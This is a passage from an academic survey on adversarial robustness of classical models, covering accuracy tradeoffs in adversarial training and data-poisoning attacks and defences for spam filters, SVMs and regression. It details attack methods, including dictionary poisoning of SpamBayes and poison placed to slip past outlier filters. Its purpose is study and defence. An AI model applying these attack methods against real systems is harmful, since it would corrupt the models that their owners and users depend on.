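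Deep networks do lose clean accuracy in practice. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9%. On MNIST at a small Euclidean radius, it did not lower clean accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues think that losses in practice are larger than the distribution requires, since a small radius lowers accuracy very little in their Gaussian model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the loss to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST improved clean accuracy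 when there were few images, but began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both trends can hold over different ranges of sample size, so neither establishes what would happen with unlimited data.

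## Bias, variance and sample size in robust training

Adversarial training on a finite training set can improve accuracy even on clean data. It shrinks the weights, which adds bias but makes the model depend less on chance patterns in the training set. Whether this helps depends mainly on the number of examples per feature.

### When shrinking the weights helps

In the earlier regression setting, with independent standard Gaussian features, ‖w₀‖₂ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard risk is 1 plus the squared bias plus the variance of the fitted weights. The table compares least squares with ridge regression at its best penalty, in the limit of many features. When there are fewer examples than features, "least squares" means the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm.

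| Examples per feature | Squared bias, least squares | Variance, least squares | Risk, least squares | Risk, best ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 2, so least squares needs more than two examples per feature to beat it. Shrinkage helps a lot in the first three rows, where the variance is large. At ten examples per feature, even the best penalty lowers the risk by only about 0.01, and too much shrinkage can easily raise it by more than that. With unlimited data, the most robust model at radius 0.5 had weights 52% as large as the true ones. That much shrinkage gives a squared bias of 0.23, about twice the variance of least squares in the last row.

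Euclidean adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression, as Sabelli showed for the course of training. It should therefore also help when examples are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. One difference is that a defender normally sets the radius to match the attacker, not to minimise the clean risk.

### The exact risk of adversarial training

Javanmard and colleagues calculated this effect for a Euclidean attacker in the proportional regime, where the number of examples n and the number of features d grow at a fixed ratio n/d. The fitted weights stay noisy because the number of examples per weight stays constant, but the risk converges to a fixed value.

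The population formulas require only two numbers, the length of the fitted weights and their distance from w₀. Both depend on the whole n × d matrix X of random training inputs, which makes them hard to calculate directly. Javanmard and colleagues used a Gaussian comparison method. They first replaced the worst perturbation with its formula and rewrote training as a min-max problem in which X appears only in the term u·Xz. Here z is the rescaled error in the weights, and u contains one auxiliary variable per example. A theorem about Gaussian processes then let them study an easier problem, with this term replaced by

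‖z‖₂(g·u) + ‖u‖₂(h·z),

where g and h contain n and d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For large n and d, the solutions of the two problems have the same length and the same distance from w₀. The easier problem reduces to one with five scalar variables, which a computer can solve quickly.

Javanmard and colleagues checked the results against simulations averaged over 100 random draws of features and noise, with signal and noise of equal strength. When there were fewer examples than features, the standard risk fell as the training radius rose from small to moderate values, most steeply for n/d close to 1. With more examples than features, the benefit weakened as n/d grew. At ten examples per feature, the risk curve was almost level at radius zero and then rose rapidly. This pattern agrees with the earlier MNIST results of Tsipras and colleagues.

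In any finite overparameterized sample, the improvement begins only above the interpolation threshold, once the model stops fitting every training example exactly.

### The moving error peak

In the table above, the risk of least squares is highest near one example per feature. At that ratio, the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly, and doing so can require very large weights. With more features, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest norm has less extreme weights. The risk therefore falls again, a pattern called double descent.

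Javanmard and colleagues also found double descent under adversarial training, with a peak that stayed near d/n = 1 at small radii and shifted to higher values of d/n at larger radii. In simulations with 60 examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the largest radius at which adversarial training still fits the data exactly increased with the number of features. Training at a larger radius therefore requires more features for an exact fit, which may explain the shift in the peak. In the regression model of Javanmard and colleagues, the lowest standard risk always occurred with fewer features than an exact fit requires, so the second descent never reached the overall minimum.

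These curves show the total risk. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured bias and variance separately. For deep networks, they split the training set in half, trained a network on each half and estimated the variance from how much the two networks disagreed. They compared the average prediction with the recorded labels, so their bias term also includes any label noise.

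On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the risk. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit its attacked training examples. Yu and colleagues defined this threshold as the point where the training error under attack exceeds 2%. A larger radius makes the training set harder to fit, as a smaller network does, and they see the variance peaks in both cases as forms of the same phenomenon.

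Yu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in logistic regression with a Euclidean attacker. They tested it on two Gaussian classes with 100 features and 100 training examples, and on the construction by Tsipras and colleagues with 100 features and 150 examples. In both tests, the variance peaked where the model stopped fitting the attacked training set. The bias fell slightly before it rose, whereas in the networks it only rose. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to the simplicity of the data, since a linear classifier can already be optimal for both problems and a little robustness doesn't push it towards a wrong boundary.

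So the variance doesn't fall at every radius, even though a stronger ridge penalty always lowers it in the regression example. The results are also evidence against a common picture of adversarial training, in which the decision boundary has to curve between small boxes around the training points. If this picture were right, the variance in two dimensions should keep rising with the radius, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that it does in a simulation. When they simulated the same kind of data in 20 dimensions, the variance rose and then fell, as it did for images.

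Because bias dominated in the networks, methods that mainly reduce variance had limited benefits. Stopping training early lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias, and widening a network beyond a certain point barely changed the bias. Starting from an adversarially pretrained network mainly reduced the bias, while adding unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance.

### How much more data robustness needs

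Even when the same weights are best for clean and attacked inputs, learning them well enough to withstand an attack can take many more examples than clean accuracy requires. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where ‖θ‖₂ = √d and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy, using the weights w = yx. Under a max-norm attack of radius ε ≤ 1/4, averaging yx over about ε²√d examples is enough for 99% accuracy. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack.

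For example, suppose there are d = 10,000 features, each with class means of absolute value 1 and noise of standard deviation 5. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, but the noise in different features largely cancels on clean inputs, and the clean error is typically about 0.01%. An attacker with radius 0.25 moves each feature against its weight, so the effects add up across features. The error under attack is then about 53% with one training example, 7% with two and 0.03% with four. With 100 times as many features, and more noise so that clean classification stays equally hard, the number of examples needed under attack grows about tenfold. A classifier that used the true means as weights would easily withstand this attack, so the vulnerability comes entirely from estimation error.

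Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always 1 or −1. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, but a linear classifier needs at least about ε²d/log d examples to do much better than guessing under attack. This bound holds for radii ε up to a constant multiple of d^(−1/4), and at that limit it again grows roughly like √d. A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids needing the extra examples by rounding every feature back to 1 or −1 before computing the score, which undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. As the training set grew, clean accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but was only 47% accurate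 on attacked test images.

The extra data don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits adversarial risk into two parts, ordinary accuracy and the stability of predictions under perturbation. Only the accuracy part depends on labels, so unlabelled inputs can help improve stability. Zhai, Cai and colleagues proved that with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier can require almost as few labelled examples as learning an ordinary one. Their method also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

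### When more data lowers clean accuracy

With more data, adversarial training gets closer to the best robust model, but that model may be worse on clean inputs than one trained on less data. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, using the linear loss −y(w·x) and a limit on each weight.

Suppose there is one feature with mean y and noise of standard deviation 2, and the weight must lie between −1 and 1. If u is the average of yx over the training set, adversarial training with radius ε maximises wu − ε|w|. The best weight is 1 if u exceeds ε, −1 if u is below −ε, and 0 otherwise. At a radius of 1.2, the feature is too weak to use, but in a small sample u can exceed 1.2 by chance. The average weight over many training sets is 0.32 with one example, 0.41 with four, 0.16 with 100 and 0.02 with 400. The expected clean loss is minus the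 average weight, so it rises as the training set grows beyond the first few examples. This is the earlier soft-thresholding result again, since with more data u gets closer to its mean of 1, which is below the radius, and the weight is more often set to 0.

Min and colleagues also describe a regime at radii slightly below the class mean, in which the clean loss falls, rises and then falls again as training data are added. When |u| is less than ε, the formula in their proof gives the weight the opposite sign to u, but the correct weight is zero. With u = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, a weight of −1 has an adversarial loss of 1.5, while a weight of 0 has a loss of 0. With the correct weight, more data always reduce the clean loss at radii below the mean, so the theorem doesn't establish this regime. They did observe it in a simulation that chose a threshold on one feature to minimise the number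 of errors under attack. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the clean error rose and then fell at radii between 0.7 and 1.

The pattern was simpler in their experiments with other linear models, where more data lowered the clean test loss at small attack radii and raised it at large ones. The switch came between radii of 0.5 and 0.7 for an SVM with two features and class means of 1 in each, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for regression with one standard Gaussian feature. When the regression feature was instead 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the switch came between 4 and 7. Min and colleagues suggest that the gaps between integer values make the Poisson data more robust, but scale is a simpler explanation. The Poisson feature has a root-mean-square value of 6.4, compared with 1 for the Gaussian feature, so an attack of a given radius changes it much less in relative terms.

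### When adversarial training lowers accuracy under attack

With few examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate against the attack it was meant to withstand. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this for attacks aimed at the useful part of the input. In their model, the first feature equals ry/2, and the other d − 1 features are noise. The attacker can change only the first feature, and by less than r/2, so that feature's sign always matches the true class y.

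Suppose there are 50 training examples, the first feature is 6y, and the other 999 features are noise with standard deviation 1. With so few examples, some combination of the noise features separates the training classes by chance, typically with a margin of about 4.4. The maximum-margin classifier weights the first feature and this combination in proportion to their margins, 6 and 4.4. Adversarial training at radius 4.5 reduces the first margin to 1.5, so the classifier relies mainly on noise. The table gives approximate error rates from their formula for an attacker with radius 4.5.

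| Training radius | Clean error | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Below 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 | Below 0.1% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 2% | 30% |

Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in the first feature, but its predictions become so much worse that the total error under attack rises. Clarysse and colleagues proved that when n is smaller than d − 1, the error under attack rises with every increase in the training radius below r/2. As examples become scarcer relative to features, the harm first grows, then shrinks once ordinary training also fails to learn the first feature. With enough examples, the noise features can no longer separate the training set, so the classifier has to use the first feature.

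This is consistent with the regression results, where adversarial training helped in small samples. The Euclidean attacker there threatens all directions equally, so training shrinks useful and useless weights alike, whereas the attacker here threatens only the useful feature, so training moves weight from signal to noise. The theorem also holds when the attacker's limit is on the sum of absolute changes, because such an attacker puts the whole change on one feature.

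Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in deep networks. They attacked CIFAR-10 images by covering a 2×2 block of pixels with a black mask. Adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than ordinary training when the training subset was small, and a lower error when it was large. Adversarial training on small samples also did harm when the attack darkened photographs of birds or blurred the bird. All of these attacks remove information about the object, so the results don't show that adversarial training on small samples does harm when the perturbations are faint and spread across the image.

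### Adding features

Overparameterized models can be robust or fragile, depending on the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a bound on how much an attack can increase the root-mean-square error of a minimum-norm interpolator on new data. The interpolator has no training error, so the bound simplifies to ε‖w‖∗. If the interpolator minimizes this dual norm, adding a feature can't increase the bound, because giving the new feature a weight of zero keeps the old fit.

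This argument fails if the interpolator minimises one norm and the attack depends on another. Suppose the only training example has target 1 and a single feature equal to 1. The only exact fit is a weight of 1. Now add 100 features, each equal to 0.1. The interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and each new feature a weight of 0.05.

| Interpolator | Euclidean norm of weights | Sum of absolute weights |
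| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 1 | 1 |
| 101 features, smallest Euclidean norm | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| 101 features, smallest sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

The new features make the Euclidean interpolator safer against a Euclidean attacker, but they let a max-norm attacker move its prediction 5.5 times as far. This is the vulnerability to mismatched norms described earlier, which can grow like √d. Ribeiro and Schön had already given examples of it in overparameterized regression.

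Ribeiro and colleagues point out that models with different numbers of features are hard to compare, because adding features normally changes the inputs as well as the model, and the two effects are hard to separate. One solution is to vary only the number of random projections of the original input that the learner receives, while the attacker still perturbs the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues extended their results to this case.

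Hassani and Javanmard, in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied linear models trained on random features, which are random projections of the input passed through a nonlinear function. Such a model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays random. They derived the exact adversarial risk in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion, and found that high overparameterization can hurt accuracy under attack even after adversarial training. In the more recent analysis by Vilucchio and colleagues, described earlier, the effect also depended on the error measure.

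### Choosing the penalty norm

A learner can also add an explicit penalty to adversarial training. The penalty's norm matters most when data are scarce, and generalization bounds suggest why. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) studies max-norm attacks using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. Higher complexity allows a larger gap between training and test error. The paper proves that complexity is never lower under attack than without one, and that under attack it must grow with the number of features unless the sum of absolute weights is capped. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to other norms and determines exactly when the extra dependence on the number of features appears.

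Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, give a bound in which the attack adds at most

ε·(largest allowed ‖w‖∗)/(2√n)

to the complexity. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 features and a max-norm radius of 0.1, this term is 0.05 if the Euclidean norm of the weights can be at most 1. If the sum of absolute weights can be at most 1, it is only 0.0005. The second limit allows far fewer models, so it can also exclude accurate ones, and the bound alone doesn't settle which penalty is better.

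The same paper therefore derives the exact errors for adversarially trained classifiers with different penalties, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and a linear rule determines the labels, possibly with noise. The fitted weights affect the clean error and the error under attack only through their alignment with the true weights, their Euclidean norm and their dual norm. Simulations with 1,000 features matched the theory.

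When a max-norm attacker had a large radius and examples were scarce, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights gave a lower error under attack than a squared Euclidean penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues expected the Euclidean penalty to be better without an attack, because the data are Gaussian. To study attacks of intermediate strength, they used the penalty |w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r, which is the lasso penalty at r = 1 and the ridge penalty at r = 2. With one example per feature, the best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack grew stronger, so neither standard penalty was optimal at intermediate radii.

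With very few examples, the lasso penalty has an advantage because an attack can overturn fewer of the classifier's correct predictions. The share of predictions that are correct but can be overturned falls to zero as n/d approaches zero, but only with the lasso penalty. The clean error approaches 50%, so at this extreme the lasso penalty only keeps the classifier from doing worse than guessing under attack. It is useful in practice at somewhat larger sample sizes, where the classifier has learned something and the choice of penalty still matters.

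Vilucchio and colleagues also studied attackers who can change some directions in the data more easily than others. Penalising the matching dual norm, which counts weights most in the directions easiest to attack, gave the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with the attack radius. The comparisons use the best penalty strength for each norm, but a defender with little data would have to estimate that strength.

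## Poisoned training data

A poisoning attack changes the training set, whereas the attacks described so far alter inputs only after training. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error, if possible until the model is unusable. A targeted attack changes the prediction for one or a few inputs, such as the attacker's own loan application, and leaves most other predictions unchanged.

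Most experiments on linear models study indiscriminate attacks by someone who knows the clean training data and the learning algorithm, and who can add examples but can't change or remove existing ones. As in the earlier two-level problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned points knowing that the victim will then minimise the training loss on all the data. With n clean examples, the attacker can add at most qn points, so q = 3% allows three for every 100 clean examples. Every added point must lie in a permitted region, which reflects the data format, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and any filter that the poison has to pass.

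### How a poisoned point moves the weights

Suppose 100 clean examples have a single feature with a mean square of 1, and least squares without an offset gives a weight of 1. Adding a point (x, y) changes the weight to

(100 + xy)/(100 + x²).

If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the most harmful point is (1, −1), which lowers the weight only to 0.98. If they can lie between −10 and 10, the single point (10, −10) lowers the weight to 0.

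The attacker can't try every combination when there are many features and many poisoned points, but convexity lets them calculate how the weights respond to a small change in a poisoned point. The slope of the training loss is zero at the fitted weights. Moving a poisoned point slightly changes the slope at those weights, so the weights have to shift until it is zero again. In the example, half the slope is 100(w − 1) + x(xw − y). At the point (1, −1), raising x increases this expression at a rate of 2.96, while raising w increases it at a rate of 101. The weight therefore falls by 2.96/101 ≈ 0.029 per unit of x. With many weights, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations instead of retraining the model for every small move.

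An attacker can work out where training will end because a zero gradient identifies the global minimum of a convex loss. For neural networks, attackers have to approximate this numerically. Even for linear models, though, the attacker's own optimization problem isn't convex. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the damage measured in an experiment is only a lower bound on what the best attack could do.

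### Filling a spam filter's training mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from word counts and doesn't minimise a loss. Before some smoothing, a word's spam score is

(share of spam containing it) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

Suppose the filter trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.68.

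The score of one word doesn't depend on the others, so including more words never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore send the whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But 1% understates the size of the attack, because the attacker's messages are very long. At 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

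A targeted version of the attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. When 300 attack messages were added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes filtering too much worse. RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't detect the targeted attack, which causes a future message to be misclassified, because that message isn't in the validation data. The test used training sets of only 20 messages, in which a single message has an unusually large effect. Another defence reset the filter's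 thresholds after the attack. Legitimate mail then no longer ended up as spam, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure".

### One point against an SVM

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses gradient ascent to poison an SVM's training data. The attack copies an example from one class, gives it the other label, and moves it in small steps that raise the hinge loss on separate validation data. It can compute the gradient because the SVM's solution changes smoothly with the poisoned point, as long as the same examples stay exactly at margin 1 and the same ones stay below it. The attack also works with nonlinear kernels, for which earlier attacks had produced points in the kernel's feature space that might not correspond to any real input.

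Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs on 100 MNIST images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the mislabelled image that the attack started from. The attack also changed the images in recognisable ways, such as straightening the lower part of a 7 so that it looked more like a 1.

These runs are examples rather than averages, and results varied widely between random samples. One image in a training set of 100 has much more influence than one in a set of thousands. In later experiments on all 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s, this task was hard to poison.

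### Regression and the trimming defence

In regression, the attacker can choose a poisoned point's target value as well as its features. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that changes both together, and applies it to least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Each step pushes the target farther from the original model's prediction, which pulls the fitted model in the same direction.

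Tests of the attack used three datasets, each cut to 1,400 records. A third of the records in each were used for training. All features and targets lay between 0 and 1.

| Prediction task | Records available | Features after encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 5,700 patients | 167 |
| Interest rate on a loan | 887,383 loans | 89 |
| Sale price of a house | 1,460 houses | 275 |

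The attacker controlled between 4% and 20% of the training set. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. Choosing the targets well made a large difference. For the lasso on house prices with 20% poison, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers produced an error of 0.054, while the best new attack produced 0.369. On the warfarin data, 8% poison changed the lasso's recommended dose by at least 75% for half of the patients, and 20% poison changed it by at least 139%.

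A much faster attack needs only the mean and covariance of the data and the ability to query the model. The attacker draws random points from a normal distribution, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme target value produces the larger loss. This attack was usually somewhat weaker than the optimised one, but on the house data it took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took over five minutes.

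The defence, called TRIM, looks for the n examples that a linear model can fit best:

1. Fit the model to n randomly chosen examples.
2. Calculate the residuals of all examples and keep the n examples with the smallest ones.
3. Refit the model and repeat until the loss stops falling.

With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's, and on the house data the lasso did 6.4% better than without poison. Other defences were unreliable. On the house data, Huber's loss, which grows more slowly than the square for large errors, made ridge regression 3.28 times worse than no defence at all, and RONI made it 18% worse. Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to poison that is distributed much like the clean data, and to RONI failing to detect points that each do little harm.

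TRIM also has a guarantee, with a short proof. Suppose n of the examples are clean and qn are poisoned. The best choice of n examples, with the best model for them, has a total loss no larger than that of the n clean examples with the clean model. At least (1 − q)n of the chosen examples must be clean. For least squares, the mean squared error on these clean examples is therefore at most

(clean model's mean squared error) / (1 − q).

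With q = 20%, this is 1.25 times the clean error. The guarantee doesn't cover the other clean examples, which may be up to a fifth of the total, and the model could do badly on them. It also applies only to the best possible subset, whereas TRIM can stop at a worse one. TRIM also needs to be given the number of poisoned points, which a real defender would have to guess. Jagielski and colleagues optimised their attacks against regression without trimming, so the near-perfect results don't show how TRIM would do against an attacker who anticipates it.

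### Bounding the damage after filtering

Testing a defence on known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do by adding training points. In their setup, the defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier with a convex loss.

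Suppose some set of weights has an average hinge loss of 0.03 on clean data, and the worst point that can pass the filter costs it a loss of 2. With three poisoned points per 100 clean ones, its total loss per clean example is at most 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Training minimises this total, so the victim's weights can't have a higher one, whatever the poison. Their loss on the clean examples alone must also be at most 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the victim misclassifies at most 9% of the clean training examples. In general, the limit is

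minimum over w, b: average clean loss + q × (largest loss at any permitted point).

The algorithm finds the limit on the combined loss by alternating between choosing the worst permitted point for the current weights and adjusting the weights. The chosen points also form an attack, which nearly reaches this limit when the dataset is large because the loss is convex.

The limit applies to test error only if training and test losses are close and the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. Calculating it also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences during design, not for guaranteeing the safety of a deployed model.

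"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tests two filters used together. One removes points far from the mean of their class, and the other removes points far from that mean along the line between the two class means. When the filters used the true class means, no attack with 30% poison could push the test error above 7% for MNIST 1s and 7s, or above 10% for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs with features from a pretrained network. The strongest attack found reached only 4%. On IMDB, a collection of reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same filters.

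A real defender has to estimate the class means from the poisoned data. The two image datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated means, which rotated the line between them and let much more extreme points through. The error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The next section covers robust estimates of the mean, which address this weakness.

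### Attacks designed to pass filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters. Besides the two above, they used filters that remove points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points outside the few directions in which most of the data vary. Each filter removed 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but their three new attacks did.

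The new attacks place all the poison at no more than two locations, one for each label. An unusual point with dozens of identical copies has very close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps it. Concentrating the poison does not weaken the attack. In an SVM, each poisoned point with a margin below 1 adds −yx to the slope of the loss, so copies of the average point have the same effect as the original points. If the permitted region is convex, the average point lies in it too.

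One of the attacks also avoids the two-level problem by first choosing the weights where training should end. These decoy weights have a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. The attacker finds them by training on the clean data plus relabelled copies of test examples on which the original model has a high loss. The attacker then looks for poison that makes the gradient of the training loss zero at the decoy weights, so that training ends there. The attacker also requires the poison to have a low loss under the decoy weights, so that it gets past the loss filter too.

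With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. They barely affected the error on MNIST 1s and 7s, as the earlier limit predicts. Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the test set and the defender's regularization strength, which a real attacker might not. They also considered only automatic filters, so a person might still notice that a poisoned message is nonsense.

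Stronger regularization can make poisoning worse, although it limits the influence of any single example. A poisoned point stops influencing an SVM's training once its margin reaches 1. Large weights can sometimes fit a few unusual points this well without changing much else, but a strong penalty rules out such weights, so the poisoned points continue to influence the model.

### Why some datasets resist

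Suya and colleagues compared four of the strongest attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with 3% poison and no defence. The attacks usually did similar damage on the same dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets. The table shows the increase in test error in percentage points. Its last two columns show the distance between the class means relative to the standard deviation within classes and to the width of the permitted region, all measured along the weight vector of the SVM trained on clean data.

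| Dataset | Clean SVM error | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic regression | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
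| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The increase on Dogfish is about 9 points in the paper's text, slightly more than in its table. Clean error doesn't reliably indicate how well a dataset resists poisoning. Adult has by far the highest clean error but is hard to poison. Removing the 3% of Enron messages nearest the boundary nearly eliminates the clean error but leaves the dataset just as vulnerable.

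A one-dimensional case shows how class separation, spread and the permitted region affect a poisoning attack. Two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with the same standard deviation, and the attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. The learner minimises the hinge loss but can choose only the threshold and whether the weight is +1 or −1. Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack places all the poisoned points at the two ends, labelled +1 at −u and −1 at u. Depending on u, the attack either moves the threshold or reverses the weight, so that the model assigns most inputs to the wrong class.

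Suppose the class means are −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and q is 3%. Reversing the weight raises the average loss on clean data by 2.92. Placing half the poison at each end adds 0.03 × (1 + u) to the loss of the correct weight and nothing to that of the reversed weight, so the learner switches to the reversed weight once u exceeds about 96. Below that, the attacker can move the threshold by only 0.12, which hardly affects the error. The table shows the same calculation for less favourable data.

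| Class means | Standard deviation | Clean error | Error after moving the threshold | u needed to reverse the weight | Error after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±2 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 96 | 97.7% |
| ±2 | 2 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 88 | 84.1% |
| ±1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 | 84.1% |

Reversal is easier when the classes are closer together, when each class is more spread out, or when the permitted region is larger. A region this wide is more realistic with many features than with one, because each feature adds to the width. If every feature can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the width of the region along the weight vector is the sum of the absolute weights, which also determines how far a max-norm attacker can move the score at test time. The region is about 100 times as wide as the distance between the class means in Enron, but only about four times as wide in the MNIST 1s and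 7s.

For real data, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the damage, using the same reasoning as the certificate above. Their other evidence is mostly correlation across a few datasets. But when they gradually changed one factor for the 1s and 7s and held the other fixed, the vulnerability gradually changed too. In another test, they trained linear models to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from increasingly well-trained networks. Both ratios rose as the features improved, and the damage from poisoning fell, with a correlation of −0.98.

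However, the ratios don't predict how much damage poisoning does. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the two class-mean filters, the ratio of separation to region rose from 0.01 to 0.11, higher than for undefended Dogfish. Poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, which may explain why the filters helped so little.

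Resistance to four attacks also doesn't prove resistance to every attack, since stronger ones may exist. The evidence is strongest for the 1s and 7s, because Steinhardt and colleagues' limit covers every attack that adds points, under their assumptions and with their filters in place. There is no comparable evidence here for Adult or for the 6s and 9s.

### Targeted attacks through labels

Resistance to indiscriminate poisoning doesn't protect every individual prediction. An input near the decision boundary can change class after a small shift in the weights that hardly affects the overall error. Suya and colleagues discuss a 2022 conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi about attacks on individual predictions. Under this conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, a training set of N examples should tolerate a number of poisoned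 examples proportional to N/m. Inputs that need many examples to learn would then be easy to attack even when the training set is large. The conjecture also covers attackers who delete or modify examples, so it may be too pessimistic about those who can only add them. It is also hard to apply because m is usually unknown.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, who can change training labels but not features. This attacker knows that the victim will use a linear classifier but doesn't know the loss or the training procedure. Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful if some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the target the desired class. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found a test image of a 0 that a linear classifier could label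 as a 4 after two training labels were changed. The victim's training procedure might choose a different classifier that also fits those labels, so two changes may not be enough in practice.

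## Estimators that withstand corrupted training data

Unlike TRIM, which can settle on a bad subset of the training data, some estimators have proven guarantees against every attack on a given share of the examples. The proofs rely on assumptions about the clean data, and the estimators with the strongest guarantees often need more examples or computing time than a defender has.

### Contamination models and breakdown points

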